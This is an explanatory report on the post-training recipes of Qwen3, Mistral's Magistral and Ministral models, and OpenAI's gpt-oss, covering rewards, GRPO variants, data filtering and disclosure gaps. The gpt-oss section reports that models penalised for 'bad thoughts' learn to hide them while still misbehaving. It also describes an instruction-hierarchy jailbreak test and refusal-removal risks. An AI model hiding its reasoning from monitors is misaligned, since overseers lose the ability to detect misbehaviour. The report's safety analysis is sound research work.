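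Alibaba is more specific about keeping test questions out of the training data. It removed any training text that shared at least 13 tokens with a test question, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent, if those tokens made up at least 60% of the shorter text. For a 40-token question and a longer training text, the threshold is 24 shared tokens. A thorough paraphrase of a test question would pass this filter. Any such leaks would matter beyond Alibaba, because many researchers use Qwen base models to test claims about reinforcement learning.

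### Qwen3: a cold start from an earlier reasoning model

Qwen3 has a thinking mode but can also answer directly. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers eight models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, all under the Apache 2.0 licence. The two flagships, Qwen3-32B and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through four stages:

1. SFT on cold-start data
2. reinforcement learning on reasoning problems
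3. thinking-mode fusion, which is SFT on answers with and without written reasoning
4. general reinforcement learning on more than 20 tasks

For the cold start, Alibaba collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, each with a verified answer or test cases. It used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the largest post-trained Qwen2.5 model with public weights, to find and remove questions whose answers are hard to check, including questions with several parts and requests for general writing. Alibaba also dropped every question that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could answer correctly without step-by-step reasoning, so that the new model would not learn to rely on superficial guesses. It used the same model to label each question by field, which helped keep the fields in balance.

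QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba, then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. If it kept failing, human annotators assessed the responses. If it succeeded at least once, Alibaba still threw out solutions that

- reached a wrong final answer
- repeated themselves a great deal
- were clearly guesses without enough reasoning behind them
- had a summary that didn't match the reasoning
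- mixed languages or changed style inappropriately
- looked too similar to questions set aside for validation.

Alibaba used only part of the remaining data for the cold start. It wanted to use as few examples and training steps as possible to show the model what reasoning looks like, because too many would limit what the model could learn later. Meta gave a similar reason for keeping SFT light in Llama 4. Neither company says how many examples it used.

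Anyone can download Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and QwQ-32B, so outsiders could run similar filters and generate similar solutions. This is an advantage over Gemma, whose teacher models Google doesn't name. Outsiders would still need the problems, the instructions for the filtering model and the number of solutions per problem. Their results would also depend on how QwQ-32B was trained, for which the Qwen3 report cites only a blog post.

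### 3,995 questions and 170 steps

The second stage used just 3,995 query-verifier pairs, each a question with a way to check the answer. Alibaba chose questions that the model had not seen in the cold start but could learn from, and that were as hard as possible and covered a wide range of topics. Over 170 steps of GRPO, Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

Reinforcement learning after the cold start, the comparable stage for DeepSeek's R1, also raised the AIME score by 15 points, from 59.0 to 74.0. DeepSeek lists at least 80,000 reasoning questions, about 20 times as many as Alibaba used. This suggests that a small set of well-chosen questions can be enough, but it doesn't show that 3,995 questions can turn any model into a strong reasoner. Qwen3's pre-training had already included a stage of about five trillion tokens with extra science, code and reasoning.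 The model had also learned from the solutions of QwQ-32B, whose AIME score of 79.5 it passed only during reinforcement learning.

Alibaba reports that large batches and many responses per question helped. The reason is probably that hard questions otherwise give GRPO too little to work with. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and GRPO samples $n$ responses, the chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers is

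$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If a model solves a question one time in ten, the chance that at least one response is correct is 57% with eight responses, the number used for Qwen2.5, and 99.9% with 64. When no response is correct, the question provides no training signal.

The Qwen3 report doesn't give the number of responses or the batch size, so readers can't tell how often the model saw each question. If each step used 256 questions, as for Qwen2.5, 170 steps would amount to about 11 passes through the set, and larger batches would mean more passes.

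Alibaba also used responses for more than one update and controlled the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If entropy falls too far, the model keeps writing nearly the same response and stops finding better ones. Alibaba kept entropy steady or slowly rising, and says the whole run then needed no manual changes to the settings. It doesn't publish the settings or explain how it controlled entropy.

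### One model with two modes

After the second stage, the model could reason at length, but Alibaba also wanted quick answers to simple requests without running a second model. It therefore fine-tuned the model on a mixture of two kinds of examples. For thinking mode, the model answered the cold-start questions again, and Alibaba selected from its responses by rejection sampling. Training on the model's own output was meant to protect the reasoning ability it had just gained. For direct answers, Alibaba put together examples of coding, mathematics, writing, role-play, translation and other tasks, and checked their quality with automatically generated checklists.

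A short flag in the user's message or the system prompt switches the model between thinking and non-thinking modes. Responses in the non-thinking training examples still have a thinking section, but it is empty. This keeps the format the same in both modes and lets developers force a direct answer by inserting the empty section themselves. Some thinking-mode examples have no flag, which makes thinking the default. In longer conversations, Alibaba inserted several flags at random and trained the model to follow the latest one.

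The model also learned to answer from unfinished reasoning, an ability that Alibaba says it did not train explicitly. Users can set a limit on the length of the reasoning. When the model reaches the limit, the software stops the reasoning and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the solution must follow now. The model then answers. Scores in mathematics, coding and science rose smoothly as Alibaba raised the limit.

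Alibaba's account of its thinking mode is far more useful than Google's for Gemma 4 because a developer could build a similar mode from it. The developer would still have to find the dataset size and the balance between the two kinds of examples by experiment.

### Three kinds of reward for more than 20 tasks

The last stage covered more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. The report doesn't list the tasks, but it groups the abilities they were meant to improve: following instructions, using the right format (including the right mode), writing answers that people like, using tools over several turns with feedback from a real environment, and handling specialised tasks, such as answering from retrieved documents without making things up.

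Alibaba used three kinds of reward:

| Reward | How it works | Reason for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | A program checks the response | Precise, and hard to exploit if well designed |
| Model-based with a reference answer | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares the response with a known answer | Accepts correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Model-based without a reference answer | A reward model trained on human preferences gives a score | Covers open-ended requests |

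DeepSeek divided its rewards similarly for V3. The judge for the second kind of reward is public, but its instructions and the reward model for the third kind are not. The report also doesn't say which tasks used which reward, how Alibaba weighted the rewards, how long the stage lasted, or which algorithm it used. The algorithm may again have been GRPO.

It does show what the last two stages changed. These are the scores for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode:

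| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| ToolUse (Alibaba's own test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| CounterFactQA (Alibaba's own test of questions with false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |

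The model got much better at general tasks and slightly worse at the hardest mathematics and programming. Its AIME score fell by 2.4 points, which is less than one of the test's 30 questions on average. Alibaba suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and says it accepted this loss to make the model more versatile.

After fusion, the model still did not switch modes reliably. It scored 88.7 on Alibaba's test of whether it obeys the mode flags, rising to 98.9 after general reinforcement learning. The mode also greatly affects performance on hard problems. With the same weights, the finished Qwen3-32B scores 81.4 on the 2024 AIME with thinking and 31.0 without it.

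### Smaller models for a tenth of the computing time

Alibaba trained the other six Qwen3 models by distillation in two phases instead of the four stages. Five of them have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and the sixth has 30 billion but uses only three billion for each token. In the first phase, each model learned from responses that larger models had generated in both modes. The second phase was on-policy distillation, with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher. DeepSeek later used on-policy distillation for V4, with many more teachers.

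To compare this second phase with reinforcement learning, Alibaba started both from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint and used only mathematics and programming questions.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | Solved at least once in 64 tries | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.0 | not given |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
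| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation produced a better model than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the GPU hours. DeepSeek had likewise found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model improved more from training on R1's responses than from reinforcement learning. But the 1,800 hours for distillation do not include training the teacher. Alibaba also says its full distillation method takes a tenth of the GPU hours of all four stages, but it does not publish the hours behind that comparison.

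The third column also supports the claim that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve, while reinforcement learning only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve. This evidence is thin because the test has only 30 questions, so the difference between 90.0 and 93.3 is a single question. The 2025 AIME shows the same pattern, again with a difference of one question.

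Outsiders can come closer to repeating the distillation than any other part of the Qwen3 recipe, because both teachers' weights are public. They would still have to choose their own questions and settings, and guess which teacher trained which student.

### The two reports item by item

Alibaba did not simply disclose more or less from one generation to the next.

| Item | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
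| SFT examples | Over 1 million | Not given |
| SFT learning rate and passes | Given | Not given |
| Preference pairs | About 150,000 for DPO | Not given |
| Reinforcement learning questions | Not given | 3,995 for reasoning, none given for general tasks |
| Responses per question | 8 | "High number" |
| Reinforcement learning steps | Not given | 170 for reasoning |
| Reward | One reward model, six criteria with definitions | Three kinds, over 20 unlisted tasks |
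| Models that filtered or wrote data | Some named | The main ones named |
| Scores after separate stages | None | Three stages for Qwen3-32B |
| Computing time | Not given | One comparison for Qwen3-8B |
| Safety | Two reward criteria, scores for the reward model | No post-training step mentioned |

The Qwen2.5 report is more useful for setting up SFT and DPO because it gives numbers to start from, while the Qwen3 report helps more with deciding which stages are worth running. Neither report gives the learning rate for reinforcement learning.

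The most striking change from Qwen2.5 is how little the Qwen3 report says about safety. It mentions safety only in a passage on pre-training, as one of several labels that Alibaba applied to over 30 trillion tokens of text to help filter and mix the data. The post-training section describes no safety data, harmlessness reward or refusal training, and the evaluation includes no safety benchmark. Alibaba says its human preference data was for helpfulness, engagement and style.

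The report describes every stage and its aims, so the lack of a safety stage is some evidence that Alibaba didn't run a separate one for Qwen3. The models may still have had some safety training, since the preference data may have included refusals and the models could have picked up some caution from responses written by other Qwen models. The report doesn't show how much, so anyone who wants to deploy Qwen3 has to test it themselves.

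### Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8: more weights, shorter documents

Alibaba released eight sizes of Qwen3.5 between 16 February and 2 March 2026, according to Qwen's list of releases. The list points readers to a blog post and model cards. The full report had not been published by November, when *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in post-training, listed it as "forthcoming".

The model cards contain very little about post-training. In its card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, Qwen writes that it scaled reinforcement learning across "million-agent environments" with increasingly complex tasks. This could mean a million environments or a million agents, and the card doesn't describe the tasks or the rewards. Digital Watch's *Qwen3.5 debuts with hybrid architecture and expanded multimodal capabilities* adds that the aim was to do well across many tasks instead of optimising for a few. Information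 about the engineering is easier to find. According to The Decoder, Alibaba ran data collection, response generation and training on separate groups of GPUs and synchronised the model's parameters between them.

Alibaba did continue to publish some base weights, but the model card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base leaves it unclear whether that model was post-trained. The card describes the model as "pre-trained only" but lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training", which may be left over from the card for the post-trained version. It also says that Alibaba trained the tokens that mark turns in a conversation, to make later fine-tuning more efficient, so the model has presumably seen at least some text in chat format. Researchers who want to measure the effect of a new post-training recipe need to know whether the model they start from has already been post-trained.

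The largest Qwen3.5 model has 397 billion parameters. Its model card covers the post-trained weights. According to the card, the paid online version, Qwen3.5-Plus, has extra features such as built-in tools. People who download the weights don't get these features, just as people who download DeepSeek's weights don't get its safety filter.

Qwen3.8 followed on 3 August 2026, with 2.4 trillion parameters and a focus on coding and office work, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). Alibaba published the weights nine days later. They were the first open weights for a model in its top "Max" class, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026). A 27-billion-parameter version, released on 14 August, has a new setting that adjusts the depth of reasoning to the difficulty of the task, according to 每日经济新闻's *阿里千问正式开源Qwen3.8系列模型* (2026). The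 article does not explain how Alibaba trained the model to use this setting.

The only detail about post-training in the press coverage is a phrase in *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源* (祝, 2026), which says that Alibaba scaled up reinforcement learning in real environments together with computing power. None of these articles mentions base weights or a technical report for Qwen3.8, but this is weak evidence that they don't exist, since short news items often leave out such details. 凤凰网科技 also says developers can now reproduce the model as well as fine-tune it, but the weights alone are enough only for fine-tuning.

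## Mistral: short notes on chat models and a full account of Magistral

Mistral, a French developer, has published some of the briefest accounts of post-training and one of the most detailed. Its early papers cover the chat models in a few sentences. Its June 2025 paper on Magistral, the company's first reasoning model, gives reward values, dataset sizes and a list of failed experiments.

### A few sentences on the chat models

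In *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), Mistral says it fine-tuned the chat version on public instruction datasets from Hugging Face, without proprietary data or "training tricks". It doesn't name the datasets, so outsiders can't reproduce the fine-tuning.

The paper's safety measure is a four-sentence system prompt with instructions to avoid harmful content. With this prompt, the model refused all 175 unsafe requests in Mistral's test, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.84 to 6.58. Anyone who runs the weights can leave the prompt out, and Mistral doesn't report how many of the requests the model refused without it.

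*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of the chat version of Mixtral 8x7B in one sentence, as SFT on "an instruction dataset" followed by DPO on "a paired feedback dataset". It gives no dataset sizes, sources or training settings. It also states in the introduction that the chat version shows reduced bias, but the scores in its bias section are for the base model.

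Some later models seem to have no paper. The Magistral paper cites only web announcements for Mistral Large 2 (2024) and Mistral Medium 3 (2025). NVIDIA's model card for Mistral Small 4, *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, lists the collection of training data as "Undisclosed".

### Magistral's starting point

*Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. Mistral made Magistral Medium by training Mistral Medium 3 with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. It trained Magistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, first on Magistral Medium's solutions and then with reinforcement learning. Mistral released only Magistral Small's weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence.

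Mistral says it trained Magistral Medium "with RL alone", meaning that it did not train the model on worked solutions from another reasoning model. But the run started from the chat version of Medium 3, so Magistral's recipe also includes that model's undocumented post-training. DeepSeek, by contrast, started R1-Zero from a base model.

### A reward in four parts

The reward for a response $y$ is the sum

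$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{language}} + r_{\text{length}}$$

- **Format** is worth 0.1. The response must put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and give the answer in a set form, which is a box for mathematics and a code block for programs. If it doesn't, the total reward is 0 and grading stops.
- **Correctness** is worth 0.9. A program compares mathematical answers with the known one and treats different ways of writing the same expression as equal. Code must pass all of 20 randomly chosen tests.
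- **Language** is worth 0.1 if a classifier finds that the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language. Mistral translated 10% of the English problems into six other languages for this purpose.
- **Length** costs up to 0.1. The penalty starts at a threshold and grows steadily until the response reaches the maximum length.

Mistral gives the threshold, which was 32,000 tokens by the end of training, but not the maximum. Suppose the maximum is 40,000, and the model answers a French problem correctly, in French and in the right format, using 36,000 tokens. The response is halfway through the penalty zone, so it loses 0.05. The table compares this response with three variants of the same length.

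| Response | Format | Correctness | Language | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all in French | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 1.05 |
| Correct, but reasons in English | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Wrong, all in French | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Correct, but without the tags | 0 | not graded | not graded | not graded | 0 |

Among responses in the right format, correct ones score at least 0.9 and wrong ones at most 0.2. But a correct response in the wrong format scores lower than a wrong response in the right format, so training strongly favors learning the format early.

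Mistral also publishes the system prompt it used in training and reports that results were quite sensitive to the prompt's wording. Telling the model to be "as casual and as long as you want" made its responses more varied, which helped it find new solutions.

### What Mistral changed in GRPO

With all the changes, the objective for one group of responses is

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

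where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of the new to the old probability of its token $t$, and $\hat{A}_i$ is its advantage.

**No divergence penalty.** Magistral's training omits the term that penalises distance from a reference model. Mistral found that the model moved far from its starting point with or without the penalty, and judged that it wasn't worth keeping a copy of the reference model in memory to measure the distance.

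**One average over all tokens.** Mistral adds up the losses for all tokens in the group and divides by the total number of tokens. The usual formula averages within each response first, which gives tokens in long responses less weight, so training does less to discourage long mistakes.

**Advantages scaled across a minibatch.** Mistral subtracts the group's mean reward, as usual, but then divides by the standard deviation of the whole minibatch, which covers many problems. This is meant to avoid the extra weight that standard GRPO gives to very easy and very hard problems. It also keeps small differences in reward from producing large advantages. For example, if four responses are correct but one mixes languages, the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.0. Standard GRPO gives the last one an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer. If the minibatch's standard deviation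 is 0.45, Mistral's version gives it −0.17. In Mistral's comparison, however, the choice of scaling made no significant difference to scores or response length.

**A higher upper clipping bound.** If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 past 0.012 in one batch, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. Clipping mostly holds back rare tokens, including ones that might start a better line of reasoning. Mistral kept $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ between 0.26 and 0.28 for Magistral Medium. After ten batches at the limit, the rare token would reach 0.12 with a bound of 0.28, compared with 0.06 with a bound of 0.2. Mistral used 0.3 for Magistral Small because SFT had made that model's responses much less varied.

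Before forming a batch, Mistral removes groups in which every response gets the same reward. These groups provide no training signal but would still take up space in the batch, making the update smaller and noisier.

Mistral does not give $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$, the learning rate, the group size or the number of steps for its final runs. For Magistral Medium, it reports cutting the batch size from about 8,000 responses to 4,000 and then 2,000 because longer responses needed more memory.

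### From 699,000 mathematics problems to 38,000

Mistral started with 699,000 mathematics problems. It removed incomplete ones, proofs and questions with several parts, and rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the model couldn't guess. That left 501,000. Filtering by difficulty then cut the set to 38,000, or 5% of the original number:

1. Mistral Large 2 tried each problem 16 times, and Mistral dropped those that it never solved or nearly always solved.
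2. Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest by reinforcement learning, only to use it as a grader.
3. This stronger model tried the entire original set, again 16 times per problem, and Mistral dropped the easiest and the unsolved ones.
4. Mistral also dropped problems where most of the model's answers agreed with each other but not with the reference answer, because the reference was probably wrong.

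The second grader mattered because a weak model can fail every attempt at a hard problem, just as it would at an impossible one. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts. For a model that solves it 30% of the time, the chance is 0.3%.

For programming, Mistral collected contest problems and discarded those without solutions or enough tests. It ran the known solutions on every test, threw out tests on which the solutions disagreed too much, and corrected tests whose expected output contradicted the consensus. It also generated tests for problems that lacked them. This produced 35,000 problems, though the number of distinct problems may be lower because Mistral duplicated some to ask for both Python and C++.

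### What the training achieved

Magistral Medium solved 73.6% of the 2024 AIME, up from 26.8% for Medium 3. Mistral compares this with 71.0% for R1-Zero, but DeepSeek's expanded paper reports 77.9% for that model. Magistral Medium scored between 63.7% and 69.3% in the six other languages, so reasoning in the user's language may lower accuracy.

Mistral's results for small models contradict DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had found that a 32-billion-parameter model learned far more from R1's solutions than from reinforcement learning. Mistral trained its 24-billion-parameter model in three ways:

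| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Magistral Medium's solutions | 65.4 | 55.6 | 52.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.8 | 51.9 | 46.4 |
| Both (Magistral Small) | 70.7 | 62.8 | 55.8 |

The 2025 AIME is the better test, since Mistral used the 2024 questions to choose the SFT checkpoint for Magistral Small. On the 2025 questions and on programming, SFT did better than reinforcement learning, though by much less than in DeepSeek's experiment. One likely reason is that Magistral Medium was a weaker teacher than R1. The stronger finding is that reinforcement learning still added several points after SFT.

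Mistral also fine-tuned Medium 3 on about 1.3 million public solutions written by R1 and then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model roughly matched R1 in mathematics and programming. Mistral did not use this method for Magistral Medium, which scored 64.9 on the 2025 AIME against R1's 70.0, so training without another developer's solutions seems to have lowered its performance somewhat.

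### What did not work

Like DeepSeek, Mistral describes several failed experiments:

- **Partial credit for code.** Mistral tried rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed. Fewer groups had equal rewards, so training discarded only a third as much data. But after 250 steps, the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench than one trained on all-or-nothing rewards. Mistral suspects that partial credit rewards some solutions that are simply wrong.
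- **A bonus for varied output.** Mistral added a term that rewards entropy. On mathematics alone, entropy fell anyway. On mathematics and code together, the same setting made it rise far too much. Adjusting $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ worked better in both cases.
- **A moving reference model.** Mistral also tried a divergence penalty measured from a running average of the model's weights, as Google did in WARP, but found it simpler to adjust $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$.

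Magistral also reports a test of batch sizes that is useful to anyone repeating the work. With batches of 8,192 responses, a 3-billion-parameter model learned less well when Mistral split each batch into more than two updates. DeepSeek split batches of the same size into 16 updates for R1-Zero. DeepSeek's model was over 200 times larger and its training system was different, so 16 updates may have worked for it, but a developer who copies that setting for a small model could get poor results.

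### Missing data and safety training

Mistral didn't release the 38,000 mathematics problems or the 35,000 programming problems, and it doesn't name their sources. Outsiders could apply the same filters to public problems, using Magistral Small as the grader. For Magistral Small's SFT stage, they could start from the prompts in OpenThoughts and OpenR1, two public collections that Mistral used, but they would need another model to generate the solutions because Magistral Medium's weights are not public.

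The paper describes no safety data, safety reward or safety tests. Both models started from chat models that may have learned to refuse some requests, and long training on mathematics and code could have weakened that behavior. Mistral checked for such side effects on other skills and found that instruction following rose slightly, from 86.8 to 87.4, as did external tool use, from 87.2 to 87.4. It could have compared refusals in a similar way without any new training.

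### Ministral 3: the methods without the numbers

*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) covers models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each in a base, a chat and a reasoning version. In it, Mistral explains for the first time how it trains a chat model. The first step is SFT, in which the model learns from the output probabilities of a larger teacher. Mistral calls this teacher Medium 3 in one place and Medium 3.1 in another. A teacher that had already been through preference training always worked better than one with SFT only.

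The next stage is an online form of DPO. The model writes two responses to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability $p$ that the first is better. Mistral doesn't print its loss, but the description fits

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\log\sigma(z) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-z)$$

where $z$ is $\beta\,[\log q(y_1) - \log q(y_2)]$, the same quantity as in ordinary DPO. If $p$ is 0.6, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(z)$ is also 0.6, so training stops widening the gap there. Ordinary DPO would treat the first response as the clear winner and keep pushing. A response that gets stuck in a loop automatically loses.

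The reasoning models go through SFT, GRPO and then online DPO. Mistral refers readers to the Magistral paper for the GRPO recipe, but raises the maximum response length from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens because too many responses were cut off. It also adds a second GRPO stage for general requests, in which a language model checks each response against a list of criteria and the reward is the share of criteria met. Partial credit of this kind had failed for code, but answers to open-ended questions are more likely than programs with bugs to be partly good.

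Mistral reports that ordinary SFT made the 3B reasoning model wordy and repetitive, so it trained the model on Magistral Small's output probabilities instead. It also found that adding long reasoning examples to the chat models' data raised science and mathematics scores but introduced second-guessing into ordinary conversation.

The paper gives no post-training dataset sizes, learning rates or batch sizes, and it has no section on safety. Mistral doesn't say whether people or models ranked the responses used to train the reward model.

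### Large 4 and whether Magistral was an exception

*Magistral* stands out more for the numbers it reports than for its openness about methods. *Ministral 3* explains its training stages and failures about as clearly. But none of these four papers gives the size of a dataset used to train a chat model or describes any safety training.

Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, according to Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. When Mistral opened a preview of the model on 6 October 2026, it promised to share details of its "post-training methodology" closer to the release of the weights. It also said that it had trained the model in the same reinforcement learning environment that it offers to customers through a product called Forge.

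The weights followed on 29 October. In the accompanying post, Mistral credits three more weeks of reinforcement learning and user feedback for large gains in coding and cybersecurity. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral doesn't name the algorithm, tasks or rewards in this passage, though it had described all three for Magistral.

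Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests about cybersecurity. The requests come from three public benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat the test on the weights. This would also show how much of the caution is in the model itself. Some of it may come from separate moderation, since Mistral gave selected partners the same model with "reduced moderation" during the preview.

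## OpenAI: gpt-oss, with much on risk testing and little on training

OpenAI's document on gpt-oss has about 20 pages on safety and risk and under two on post-training, whereas Mistral's papers contain almost nothing on safety. OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had postponed the release indefinitely in July over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

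OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two text-only reasoning models, released under an Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy. The larger has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. The smaller has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion.

### Post-training by reference to o3

OpenAI says it post-trained the models with reinforcement learning techniques "similar" to those for o3, one of its proprietary reasoning models. Outsiders learn little from this, because OpenAI hasn't published o3's recipe either. Google likewise called Gemma 4's recipe similar to Gemma 3's, but readers could follow that reference to three published methods. The gpt-oss card describes the post-training data in one sentence, as a wide range of problems from coding, mathematics, science "and more".

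OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss*, differs slightly from the card. It compares the process to that for o4-mini, another proprietary reasoning model, and lists an SFT stage and "a high-compute RL stage". Both accounts could be accurate, since o3 and o4-mini may have been trained in much the same way. But the card doesn't mention a separate SFT stage, so a reader of the card alone could conclude that gpt-oss went straight to reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero did.

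Neither document explains the rewards. OpenAI probably used rule-based rewards for mathematics and coding, as DeepSeek and Mistral did. But OpenAI also writes that using similar techniques gave gpt-oss a personality like that of the models in ChatGPT. Checking final answers wouldn't do that, so some other reward, or the SFT examples, presumably shaped the tone. The announcement does name a target, the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Outsiders can read that description, but not how OpenAI turned it into examples or rewards.

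Users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high with a short line in the system prompt. On some tests, this setting matters more than model size. On the 2025 AIME, without tools, the larger model scored 50.4 at low effort, 80.0 at medium and 92.5 at high, while the smaller one scored 91.7 at high. OpenAI says only that it trained the models to support the three levels. It could have used a different length penalty for each level, as DeepSeek later did for V4, or SFT examples of different lengths.

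OpenAI describes the chat format, called harmony, much more fully. The format labels each message with its author and puts the model's messages into one of three channels, for reasoning, tool calls and final answers. OpenAI published code and a guide for the format, with advice such as deleting the reasoning from earlier answers before the conversation continues. It also trained the models to browse the web, run Python code and call functions that a developer defines, and it released basic software for each of these tools. These materials help people run gpt-oss, and someone training another model could copy the format, but OpenAI does not disclose the tasks and rewards that taught gpt-oss to use the tools.

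OpenAI does disclose that it stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits per parameter during post-training, so the model learned to work with heavily rounded numbers. In the larger model, those weights take up 61 gigabytes instead of the roughly 229 they would need at 16 bits, so the model fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

In its passage on pre-training, OpenAI also reports 2.1 million GPU hours for the larger model's training run, but it doesn't say whether that includes post-training. Readers therefore can't work out how much computing "high-compute" means, although they can work out the post-training compute for DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

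The card announces only the two finished models, with no base versions, and OpenAI's Hugging Face page presents the same two as its new language models. Outsiders therefore can't measure what post-training added. Meta, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have released base weights for at least some of their models.

### Four safety steps

OpenAI's first safety step was to remove harmful text from the pre-training data, especially text on hazardous biology, with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. Filtering is particularly useful for open-weight models because further training can remove their refusals, which may expose harmful information they learned in pre-training. If the information was never in the data, an attacker has to find it elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much text the filters removed or how much they reduced the models' knowledge.

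In post-training, OpenAI used a method it calls deliberative alignment to teach gpt-oss to refuse many kinds of request and to resist jailbreaks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a model trained this way learns the written safety policies directly and reasons about what is safe. If someone asks how to pick a lock, the model might recall the rule on illicit advice and work out whether it applies, instead of reacting to the question's resemblance to past examples. The card doesn't include the policies, give the number of training prompts or explain how OpenAI scored the answers.

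OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to follow an instruction hierarchy. When instructions conflict, the system message outranks the developer's message, which outranks the user's. OpenAI collected examples of these conflicts and "supervised" the model to obey the higher-ranking message, which could mean SFT, reinforcement learning or both. The gpt-oss models did worse than o4-mini. In one test, the system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and the user tries to get the model to say it anyway. The larger gpt-oss model passed 78.0% of the time and the smaller one 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know why the gpt-oss models did worse.

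Whoever runs an open-weight model also writes its system message. The instruction hierarchy can protect a company's chatbot against its users, but it can't stop a company or person running the model from using it to cause harm.

Fourth, OpenAI chose not to put "direct optimization pressure" on the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. OpenAI had found that reading this reasoning can help to detect misbehaviour, and that a model penalised for "bad thoughts" can learn to hide them while still misbehaving. As a result, the reasoning may contain false statements or text that breaks OpenAI's policies, so OpenAI tells developers not to show it to users without filtering or summarising it. By contrast, DeepSeek's safety reward model for R1 scored the reasoning as well as the answer.

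It isn't obvious how this claim fits with deliberative alignment, which is supposed to make the model reason about safety rules. If the SFT examples included written reasoning, as they often do for reasoning models, then OpenAI did shape the chain of thought by example. Training the model to use three levels of effort must also have affected the length of its chain of thought. OpenAI presumably means that no reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The card doesn't specify exactly what the claim covers, which researchers need to know if they use gpt-oss to study this kind of monitoring.

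### How the released models behave

OpenAI tested gpt-oss on disallowed requests, using a language model to judge whether each response was unsafe. The larger model avoided unsafe responses at least 96.7% of the time in every category of the older test set, but OpenAI says its recent models do too well on this set for it to be informative. On a newer set with longer and more realistic conversations, the larger model's scores ranged from 69.2% for non-violent illicit requests to 96.7% for sexual content about minors. It mostly did better than o4-mini on this set. On requests that used known jailbreaks, it scored at least 97.9%.

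OpenAI doesn't report how often gpt-oss refuses harmless requests, a rate Meta did measure for Llama 3. Without it, readers can't tell how much of gpt-oss's good safety record comes from refusing too often rather than from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. They can measure the rate themselves, since the weights are public.

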